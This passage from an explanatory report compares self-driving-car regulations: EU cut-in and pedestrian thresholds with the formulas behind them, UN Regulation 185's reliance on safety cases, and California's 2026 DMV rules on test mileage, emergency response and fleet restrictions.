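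| UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global regulation | Approved in June 2026, with Regulation 185 due to take effect in January 2027 | Audit of safety management, safety case, credible tests | Monitoring, reports of critical and significant occurrences |
| California's 2026 regulations | Adopted on 28 April 2026, taking effect in stages | Test miles in each phase, safety case | Reports on failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and mileage |

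**European Union.** The EU regulation comes closest to a conventional test with pass marks. For a vehicle that cuts in, it sets a time to collision above which the driverless car must avoid a crash. Its published thresholds follow from

time = *v* ÷ 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* is braking of 6 m/s², *ρ* is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

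If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the regulation requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. The rule doesn't apply in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car hit a child after slowing by about 18 km/h, according to the company's figures. A car that slowed from 15 km/h to 5 km/h would have hit the child more gently but reduced its speed by only 10 km/h. The regulation also requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but sets no numerical standard for this.

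The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3 ÷ *n* bound, showing that a system meets that target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, that is 900 million kilometres, so manufacturers have to rely on simulation and argument before launch.

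The regulation lists road works among the things a car must detect and respond to. Manufacturers must also generate scenarios beyond the listed ones to cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. A work zone is foreseeable, but one with these unusual barriers may not have been, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers it.

At run time, the car must diagnose its own faults, recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), and bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches them. While doing so, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may leave that condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. After an evasive manoeuvre, it must aim to resume stable motion "as soon as technically possible", a recovery requirement with no time limit. The event log must record the start and end of each emergency operation, but its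 timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, so a takeover as short as those in ARGUS would be hard to measure from them.

These rules cover limited uses, such as driving within a defined area or along a fixed route. A vehicle type approved through the EU's small-series scheme is limited to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap, starting with automated parking. Cars using automated parking may travel at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. This requirement is much stricter than the one for open roads, but it is plausible because a car park is a small operational design domain (ODD).

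A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the United Nations texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

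The cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark and does not rank one method above another. That flexibility suits a new technology, but two manufacturers could meet the same standard with evidence that isn't comparable.

A UN official told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The parallel global regulation isn't binding by itself. Each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

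California requires developers to test first with a safety driver and then without one, completing 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Even if a car completed 50,000 miles without a collision, the result would be consistent with a rate of about one collision every 17,000 miles. Test mileage can therefore expose an unsafe system, but most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from its safety case.

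California's in-service rules address several of the failures in the San Francisco blackout. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Crash counts omit stalls, but companies must also report immobilised cars and miles driven, which would let researchers calculate stalls per mile.

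The DMV can now restrict a fleet by size, location, speed or weather when public safety requires it. KPBS reported that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, could weaken such powers. It would stop states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law firm considers the bill's prospects uncertain. If it passed, a state with evidence from its own roads that a safety case was wrong might have less authority to act on it.
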